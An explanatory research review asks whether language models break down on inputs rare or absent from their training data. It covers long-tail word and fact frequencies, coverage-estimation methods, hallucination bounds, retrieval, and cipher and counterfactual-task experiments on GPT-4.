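# Do language models break down outside their training data?

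## What does it mean for a task to lie outside a language model's training data?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. To produce an answer, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

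The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over a large collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code. At every position the network predicts the next token, and the training program scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the true token slightly more probable. Each occurrence of a pattern contributes to an adjustment, so a pattern that occurs a million times in the collection influences the parameters far more often than one that occurs once.

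Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers show the model chosen examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever earned a reward. Post-training shapes how the model answers, and it also gives the model new material to learn from. A type of puzzle that hardly exists on the web may appear thousands of times among the practice tasks. "Training data" therefore has to include the data from both stages.

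Researchers call an input in-distribution when the training data contain enough closely similar examples for it to count as a draw from the same source, and out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data in a stated respect, such as subject, language or length. These terms once had a clear meaning. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that for decades researchers usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. Scores on such splits rose quickly, going from between 60 and 70 on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Meanwhile, other experiments kept finding failures on data from other sources.

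The training data of a model trained on much of the public web has no clear boundary. Broad pretraining increases coverage, the amount of evidence in the training data that bears on a given input. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

### Why text has a long tail

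Coverage is very uneven, which is easiest to see in word counts. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) calls the oldest known quantitative law of language. The frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, with α close to 1, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often.

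Zipf's law can be checked against the Brown Corpus, a sample of about a million words of American English. The most common word, "the", occurs 69,971 times, so the law predicts 34,986 occurrences of the second most common word and 23,324 of the third. The actual counts are 36,411 for "of" and 28,852 for "and". The law also predicts about 70 occurrences for the word at rank 1,000, seven at rank 10,000 and one or two at rank 50,000. About half of the corpus's 50,000 distinct words do occur exactly once. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* reports that 0.3% of distinct English words make up half of all running text. The many items that each appear only a few times form the long tail.

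Zipf's law is a looser approximation than its fame suggests. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books from Project Gutenberg, and the best version passed a strict statistical test on somewhat more than 40% of them. For language models, the exact exponent matters less than the skew in word frequencies, with a few words being very common and many being rare.

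Collecting more text does not eliminate rare words. A word that appears seven times in a corpus would appear about seven thousand times in one a thousand times larger, but the larger corpus would also contain new names and terms that are themselves rare. The number of distinct words keeps growing with the length of the text, though more slowly than the text itself (Heaps' law). Facts, problem types and combinations of ideas are probably spread no more evenly than words.

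### Rare inputs and absent inputs

"Outside the training data" can mean two different things. The input may be rare, so that the source of the training text would produce it only occasionally, or it may be of a kind that the source never produces.

Statisticians use a condition called overlap to distinguish inputs that are rare in training from inputs that are absent. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) state it in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* as the requirement that the ratio Q(x)/P(x) be finite for every input x, where P is the distribution of training inputs and Q is the distribution of inputs in use. This means that any text that can occur in use can also occur in training. If a type of question is a thousand times more common among users than in the training text, the ratio is 1,000, and a developer can compensate by giving each training example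 of that type a thousand times the weight. If P(x) is zero for an input that occurs in use, there are no examples to reweight, and the model can succeed only by using something it learned from other inputs.

Absence from a particular corpus does not show which case applies. If a string has probability p on each draw, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is about $e^{-pN}$. For a string with a probability of one in a trillion and a corpus of 300 billion draws, that chance is 0.74. About three in four such strings therefore never appear in the corpus, and only chance separates them from those that do.

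In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a public training collection of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for strings from scientific papers and Reddit posts that people wrote after its collection had ended. Only 5% of the two-token strings were new, compared with 98% of the ten-token strings. Almost every reasonably long sentence is therefore new word for word, and language models could not work if that alone made them fail. A model could more plausibly fail when a whole kind of input is missing from its training data, but what counts as a kind depends on how the researcher chooses to describe the inputs. If a corpus is full of sums of seven-digit numbers, one that happens to be missing is still a familiar kind of input. A sum of two forty-digit numbers is a new kind only if the researcher distinguishes sums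 by length.

### The respects in which a task can be new

Anyone who calls a task new has to say in what respect it is new. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and sorted the tests into six types: new combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, new tasks, new languages, new domains (subjects, styles or periods), and data that lack the accidental regularities of the training set. A slightly different division is more useful for present-day models, because so much of the research on them concerns particular facts and answers.

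| What is new | An example | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The birthplace of a painter whom two web pages mention | The form of the question |
| Answer | A coded message that decodes to a very odd sentence | The decoding procedure |
| Wording | A well-known puzzle with other names and numbers | The underlying problem |
| Language | A school mathematics problem in a language with little written text | The problem and its solution |
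| Combination | Two common instructions that never occurred together | Each instruction |
| Length | Twelve-digit multiplication after examples of up to six digits | The rule |
| Whole task | A game whose rules somebody invented for the test | General skills only |

In most of these rows, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. In what Hupkes and colleagues call label shift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, "15 + 26" is 41 in base ten but 42 in base nine. A task like this, which alters one usual assumption, is called a counterfactual task. Plentiful training data on the usual version can do harm here, because all of it supports the wrong answer.

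### Why "interpolation or extrapolation" is a poor test

People often say that neural networks interpolate between their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define these terms geometrically. Each example is a point in space, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

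In two dimensions, most new points fall inside the convex hull of the training data, but in many dimensions almost none do. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the chance of falling inside tends to zero as d grows, unless the training set has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points. That is some 11 trillion examples at 100 dimensions and a 28-digit number at 200. Real data behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues represented images from CIFAR, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures, by the internal features of a trained image network. With ten of those features, 92% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With twenty features 21% did, and with thirty none did. Image classifiers still do well on such test sets, so "extrapolation" in this sense covers their successes as well as their failures. These experiments used images, but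 language models represent each token by hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the same geometric problem applies to them.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that natural data do not fill the space. Images have many pixels, but they often lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had already tested an extreme case, in which the data lie on a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and new points on the curve still fell outside the hull. The size of the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the curve, even though the curve itself has only one dimension. Both sides seem to me partly right, since closeness to the data along the surface may well matter for accuracy, but the convex hull does not measure it.

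### How researchers estimate coverage

A better approach is to ask how much evidence the training data contain for a given item. This is difficult for the strongest models because laboratories rarely publish those data. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of invented words such as "wug", which psychologists use to test grammar. With a large language model, nobody outside the laboratory can check that the invented word was absent from the training data. Researchers have five ways to work around this problem.

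The most direct way to check whether text lies outside a model's training data is to count how often it appears in an open corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for strings of any length in a trillion tokens of text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs back to trillions of training tokens by finding the longest strings in an output that also appear verbatim in the training data (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Such counts are exact when the model trained on the corpus being searched. Merrill and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which trained on the Pile, predict the continuation of a string better the more often the string occurs there. For a closed model, an open corpus can only approximate the training data. String counts also miss paraphrases and translations, from which a model may learn the same thing.

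For programming languages, repository counts can be used to estimate how much training data exists. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) consists of 80 problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer GitHub repositories than Python. All five can express any computation, so every problem is solvable, but esoteric languages are often awkward by design, so the problems may be harder than they would be in Python. Repository counts also leave out manuals, forum posts and any practice material that a laboratory generates for itself.

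A third approach is to use problems written after the model's training ended. This rules out exact copies, as long as the model cannot search the web, but the model may still have trained on very similar problems. For example, this year's exam question may be last year's with the numbers changed. The test also has to be replaced over time, since the next model can train on it.

Researchers can test a model without access to its training data by changing the names, numbers or assumptions in a familiar problem and comparing accuracy on the two versions. A drop in accuracy can reveal contamination, which means that the training data contained test questions or close copies of them. Contamination is a concern even when the data is split carefully. In the Pile, Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the validation documents shared a string of 50 tokens with the training set. However, changing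 a problem can also make it harder or less clear, so accuracy may fall for that reason rather than because the new version is unfamiliar.

The last approach is to train a model from scratch on known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain practically no typing errors. The model reads the stories character by character. The experimenters then choose a share of the words and put one error into each, which lets them precisely control the distance from the training data. Studies like this can also use exact definitions such as k-coverage, which applies to combinations of parts. But they work at a small scale, and a small model trained on children's stories may lack general methods that a large model learns from varied text, so its failures may not carry over to large models.

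These methods go wrong in different ways, which is a good reason to put more trust in a finding that two of them support.

### When a failure counts as a systematic breakdown

A low score on an obscure task is weak evidence by itself. Obscure tasks are often hard, and people do badly on them too. A loss of accuracy counts as a systematic breakdown when it meets three conditions:

1. It is predictable from the training data. Someone who knew only the coverage of each test item could say in advance where the model will fail.
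2. It is large at matched difficulty, that is, in comparison with well-covered items that need the same steps or that people find equally hard.
3. It survives more scale, reasoning and tools. The loss remains in larger models, and in reasoning models, which have learned to write a long chain of thought (intermediate steps) before answering. It also remains when a harness, the software around a model, supplies such things as a calculator or a way to run code.

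Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems in Python and 30% of the same problems in a rare programming language. The gap meets the first condition if the number of repositories in each language predicts it. It meets the second only if programmers who know both languages find the problems about equally hard in each, and the third only if it persists when the model can read the manual and run its own code.

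The third condition is the strictest, and it is open to objection. A calculator can correct a model's arithmetic without changing what the network learned, so a failure that disappears with tools may still reveal a gap in the network. Results with and without tools are therefore both useful. But for the question of whether models break down, a gap that closes once the model has scratch paper is different in kind from one that remains.

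A breakdown differs from a gradual decline, in which accuracy falls by a few points each time the training data covers a task less well and recovers with more data. Measured results are less regular. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gap in performance between familiar and shifted data can follow a straight line, a bent line or a V, depending on the task, the size of the model and the length of training.

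Averages can also make abrupt failures look gradual. In more than 110 pretraining runs, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens of validation text. The average loss fell smoothly, as it nearly always does. The loss on a single token typically did not: it stayed on a high plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. They described the path of token i by

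$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i))]$$

where a is the amount of training, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, τ is the moment of the drop, λ its sharpness, Δ its size, and the term marked "post" the final plateau. The moments of the drop had a long tail of their own. Many tokens fell early and ever fewer fell later, and some never fell at all. The smooth average is what thousands of separate steps look like when added together. Wang and colleagues measured time in training rather than rarity, but the same arithmetic applies to a test score that declines gently as items get rarer: behind it there may be items that the model knows and items that it does not, in changing proportions. To tell the difference one has to sort the items by coverage and look at them separately, and facts are the easiest items to sort.

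## Do models know less about things that appear rarely in their training data?

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted facts by how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer, because string counts miss paraphrases. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted if it named both Dante and Florence. A program that recognises the names of people, places and other entities processed 2.1 terabytes of training text in about three weeks.

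The count is rough, because a document can name Dante and Florence without mentioning his birth. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. Counting only the documents that named Dante, or only those that named Florence, predicted accuracy less well. For pairs that occurred together in fewer than five documents, these simpler counts had no relation to accuracy, so having plenty of text about Dante does not help a model with a detail of his life that hardly anyone wrote down.

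Models might also do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this on a set of questions that people had answered while reading the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. That rules out confusing questions as the explanation, but it shows only that people could easily find the answers in the text, not that they would know them without it.

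The best evidence that the documents themselves matter comes from a retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages. They then grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the original model already got most of those wrong. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps and was slightly worse in general, but that slight weakness is unlikely to explain so large a loss.

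On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, nearly six million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of $10^{15}$. Neither figure deserves much trust as a forecast, because the models tested differ in size by a factor of only about 300, and even the lower figure is 5,700 times the size of the largest. The models were also all trained on the same corpus, so the trend only describes the effect of increasing size while nothing else changes.

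Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more data to help much either. The trivia facts had nearly the same order of frequency in five separately collected corpora, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

### The same pattern in twelve languages

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the relation between frequency and knowledge developed during training. It tested 1,197 facts in each of twelve languages on OLMo-7B, whose training corpus and many intermediate versions are public. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the model's probability of recalling it was weak after 41 billion tokens. It had reached 0.95 by 125 billion tokens and was 0.93 at the end of training, after 1.7 trillion. In English, the model recalled about 80% of the facts after about 209 billion tokens,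 and the remaining seven-eighths of training added very little.

The correlation of 0.93 is based on the probability of recall for groups of facts with similar counts, which averages out the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also used a single cut-off to predict whether a model would recall individual facts. In English, the best rule was to expect recall for facts found in at least 108 documents. It was right 82% of the time, compared with about 80% for a rule that always expected recall.

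In most other languages, many of the rule's mistakes were facts that the model recalled even though the rule had classed them as too rare. There were 330 such facts in Russian and seven in English. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. They found that the model's representations of the questions were closer to those of the English versions for these facts than for the rare facts it got wrong. The transfer was narrow, and much of it involved relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, so lucky guesses may account for part of it.

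### Why facts seen once lead to errors

None of this explains why a model that lacks a fact gives a wrong answer instead of none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of such errors using a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate.

Imagine a source that produces statements of fact, N of which end up in the training data. How likely is the next statement to contain a fact that the training data lack? The Good–Turing answer is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by N. To see why, remove one of the N statements at random and treat it as the next one. Its fact is new to the remaining N − 1 statements only if it occurred exactly once in the full set. The algebra agrees. A fact with probability $p_i$ occurs exactly once in N independent draws with probability $N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Writing $N_1$ for the number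 of facts that occur once, and adding up over all facts, gives

$$\frac{E[N_1]}{N} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is the expected total probability of the facts that N − 1 draws have missed.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements, and 2,000 facts occur once each. The estimate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, so about one in five further statements from the same source will contain a fact that isn't in the training data. The denominator is the number of statements, not the number of different facts. If the other 8,000 statements all repeat 500 famous facts, 80% of the different facts occur only once, but the estimate is still 20%.

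Kalai and Vempala link missing facts to errors by assuming that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in the source. Since 20% of new statements contain unseen facts, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements that it never saw. But the training data don't show which of these statements are true. For each person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right date, so nearly all of that 20% falls on falsehoods. About one in five statements of this kind that the model generates should therefore be false. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

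Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the number of questions that occur with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N. $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question c, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. At N = 10,000, the correction for sample size is 0.90. This is larger than the 20% rate in the example above, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, although a 20% error rate is still a reasonable expectation. With a billion training examples about birthdays and the same 20% rate, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%, minus δ.

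The result requires the training examples to be true and drawn independently from a source that does not change. Questions must appear with the same frequencies as in training, and wrong answers must far outnumber right ones. The facts must also be arbitrary, so that nobody could infer an unseen fact from the others.

Calibration is the condition that matters most in practice. Pretraining pushes a model towards it, because a badly calibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training need not preserve it. A model that answers when it knows the fact and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Its δ is large, so the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They attribute its persistence in finished products partly to how developers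 measure progress. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Experiments show the predicted pattern. In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which is consistent with the δ in the formula.

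### Why this limit says little about reasoning

A model cannot deduce a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, but it can learn from other pairs of numbers the rule that makes 572 < 120,523 true, even if that pair never occurred in training. Kalai and Vempala call facts like this inequality systematic, and they find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy in arithmetic does vary with how often the numbers appear in training, but that effect needs a different explanation.

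The bound does not cover most errors about arbitrary facts. BLOOM-176B missed more than 40% of the questions with about 10,000 relevant documents, and facts that common don't count toward the number of facts seen once, on which the bound is based. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause of errors on repeated facts, since the same parameters also have to store a lot of other information.

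### Equally rare words, unequal results

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) found that how often a word occurs in training does not by itself determine how well a model of a given size handles it. The study tested eight designs of small language model, training one version of each on 10 million words and another on 100 million. Part of the test uses pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sleeping on the mat", built around words of known frequency. A model passes a pair if it gives the sensible sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

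Averaged across the whole test, models trained on 10 million words scored 21 percentage points lower on the rarest words than on the most common ones, and models trained on 100 million words scored 16 points lower. But among the rarest words, the models with more training text did better on words that appeared the same number of times in their training text, even though a word that occurs four times in 100 million is ten times rarer in the language than one that occurs four times in 10 million. The comparison is imperfect because each corpus had its own test with different words, and all the models had only about 125 million parameters.

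The rest of the training text probably helps a model learn rare words. From the single sentence "The blick slept peacefully on the windowsill", a reader of English can tell that a blick, an invented animal, is not a boat. The more English a model has learned, the more it can learn from a sentence like this. Birthdays are more arbitrary than word meanings, so a million other people's birthdays don't help a model learn a new one. How well the training data covers an item therefore depends on how often the item appears and how much the rest of the data reveals about it.

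### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

When a large model from 2025 gets a rare fact wrong, the fact is often stored in the model anyway. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

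GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, yet without a chain of thought they failed to recall 25–33%. Rarity mainly affected recall. Storage of popular and obscure facts differed by a few percentage points in the strongest models, while recall often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering let the models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions. A plausible reason is that writing down related facts recreates some of the context in which the answer appeared in training.

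The definitions exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. "Obscure" here also means that few people visit the Wikipedia page, and developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in their training data. A model may well not have stored a detail from a single forum post at all. Still, the results suggest that Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation is a poor guide to present models, which have stored many obscure facts and recover a good part of the rest by reasoning.

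Models are still less accurate about obscure subjects than famous ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's longer texts scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factuality when they were about well-known entities and 0.50 to 0.63 when they were about rare ones.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found more mixed results when it measured separately how much a model produces about an entity (recall) and how much of that is right (precision). It measures popularity by an entity's number of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which is only a stand-in for training frequency. From the least to the most popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47 while its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62, so it gave fewer facts about obscure entities but got a larger share of them right. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, and Llama 4 Scout, with a recall of only about 0.09,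 hardly changed. GPT-5.4's scores fit the point about "I don't know", since a model can give fewer facts about rare subjects without being wrong about them more often.

### What search repairs

Giving the model a text that contains the answer largely removes the disadvantage of rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo, a family of open models, the 300 words of Wikipedia around the answer, accuracy rose so much on rare facts that the models did best on the questions with few relevant documents, as people had. In practice, a system has to find the passage itself. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the models with the top three paragraphs from BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The models still scored higher than they did without help at every level of rarity, although BM25 was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts.

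Dense retrievers have a more serious problem with rare names. They use a neural network to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, then look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that they do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about named entities and work mainly for entities common in their own training data. BM25 can match an unfamiliar name letter for letter, but a dense retriever must have learned a useful representation of it.

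Retrieval can even make rare words harder to predict. A nearest-neighbour language model goes through a large text and stores, for every token, the network's internal representation of the words before it. When it has to predict a new token, it looks up the most similar stored contexts, checks which tokens followed them, and mixes the result with the network's own prediction:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}$$

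*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explicit memory helps most with rare items, as researchers had hoped, using GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, and text from Wikipedia. Average prediction improved, but only common tokens benefited. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the stored text, the lookup gave the correct token a lower probability than the network alone did. Usually the rare token was not among the 1,024 neighbours, because its few stored contexts were scattered among those of other words. Its $p_{\text{kNN}}$ was then zero, and with λ set to 0.25 the mixture cut its probability by a quarter. The method looks for similar contexts rather than for a page that states the fact.

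*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports recent commercial models' scores on two separate tests. In the closed-book test, models answer from memory. Its questions cover the less frequent of the topics that many users ask about, have answers in Wikipedia, and had already proved difficult for open models. In the other test, models can use a search tool.

| Model | From memory | With search, on other questions |
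|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them does not measure how much search helps. A model's score from memory can also be low because it declined to answer some questions. The gaps between models are more informative. GPT-5 mini scores 60 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro when both rely on memory, and 16 points below when both can search.

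## Are rare tasks and unlikely answers harder even when no rare knowledge is needed?

Decoding a simple cipher takes only the alphabet and the instructions, unlike recalling a stranger's birthday, which a model must have read somewhere. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that the rest of the training data would affect accuracy even on tasks like the cipher, where knowing the rule should be enough, because a network trained to predict the next word of web text stays sensitive to how probable a text is. They expected accuracy to fall when the task is rare in web text, when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is unlikely.

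They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Nearly all of the tasks have one right answer, which a short procedure can find whatever words are involved. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They had another language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words of the new sentences ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?").

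Several of the tasks involve single letters, but language models process text as tokens, which usually span several letters. This could have made the tests unfair, so McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%.

### Common and rare versions of one task

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" There are 25 such ciphers, and the same procedure decodes them all. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the rest in C4, the collection of web pages that Kandpal and colleagues used. A shift of 1 is the obvious way to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers.

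The prompt always named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and fewer than 3% with any of the 22 less common shifts. A shift of 2 can't plausibly be that much harder than both 1 and 3. Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain the results, since 13 is the most common shift there but GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a larger share of texts that explain ciphers than C4 does.

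They found the same contrast in arithmetic. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. GPT-4 did this correctly for 33% of the numbers, but got none right when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which takes the same steps. For 328, it correctly gave 622.4 for the first function, but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the second. When the researchers chose the inputs so that both functions had the same correct answers, GPT-4 still scored 44% on the first and 0% on the second, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

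The models may have memorised pairs of temperatures, or they may have learned a procedure that they apply only in a familiar setting. Accuracy rose when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, which fits either explanation. The researchers used unusual values to make memorisation less likely, but they could not rule it out.

The sorting experiment has the best control. Alphabetical order comes up in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. This suggests that the gap with words isn't due to a general difficulty with reversing an order.

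Accuracy can fall gradually as a task becomes rarer. In Pig Latin, a children's code, "frog" becomes "ogfray". The versions tested differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". The more common a version was in web text, the more accurately GPT-4 wrote it, with accuracy ranging from 23% to 42%. McCoy and colleagues regard counterfactual tasks as a special case of rare ones.

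### Likely and unlikely answers

In the next experiments the task stayed the same and only the probability of the correct answer changed. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
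| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The word-swapping row is less clear than the others because the input and the answer share most of their text, so when the answer is unlikely, the input is too.

A counting task shows why such differences arise. GPT-4 was much better at counting lists whose length is a common number, such as 30, than lists one or two items longer or shorter. In one example it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29. A model that answers "30" for any list of about that length will always get lists of 30 right, so its high score on common numbers is partly luck. The 51% in the table is also partly luck, because a model that leans towards ordinary sentences will be right more often when the answer is an ordinary sentence.

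The researchers tested this by changing one word in an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one and encoding the result. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own". Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

### How a familiar sentence can outweigh the correct one

Bayes' rule explains how this can happen in a task with only one right answer. Let x be the coded message, A the correct sentence and B a more familiar one. Then

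$$\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the evidence from decoding, or how much better the coded message fits A than B. The second is the prior, or how much more probable A is than B before anyone looks at the message. For a perfect decoder, P(x | B) is zero because the coded form of "owl" cannot stand for "own", so the prior makes no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, so the familiar sentence keeps some probability.

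Suppose that decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, while the prior favours "own" by 1,000 to 1. Together, these odds make the wrong answer, "own", 10 times as probable as "owl". Software that picks answers at random according to these odds would still produce "owl" about once in eleven tries, but these experiments always took the most probable answer, so "owl" would never come up.

Ordinary mistakes can produce odds of 100 to 1. Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 25 wrong letters at random. "Owl" and "own" differ in one letter, so the evidence for "owl" is 0.8 against 0.2/25, or 100 to 1. If the model gets only 1% of letters wrong, the evidence rises to about 2,500 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the same prior in favor of "own". The two words are equally likely at an error rate of about 2.4%.

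This simple model also explains what the wrong answers look like. At an error rate of 20%, each letter that differs multiplies the evidence against an alternative by 100, so an alternative that differs in two letters needs a prior advantage of more than 10,000 to 1. Wrong answers should therefore stay close to the correct text when the language model decodes fairly well. When its decoding is little better than guessing, the evidence is close to 1 to 1, so the answer depends mostly on the prior. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-letter changes away from the correct ones. With a shift of 10, which is rare, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

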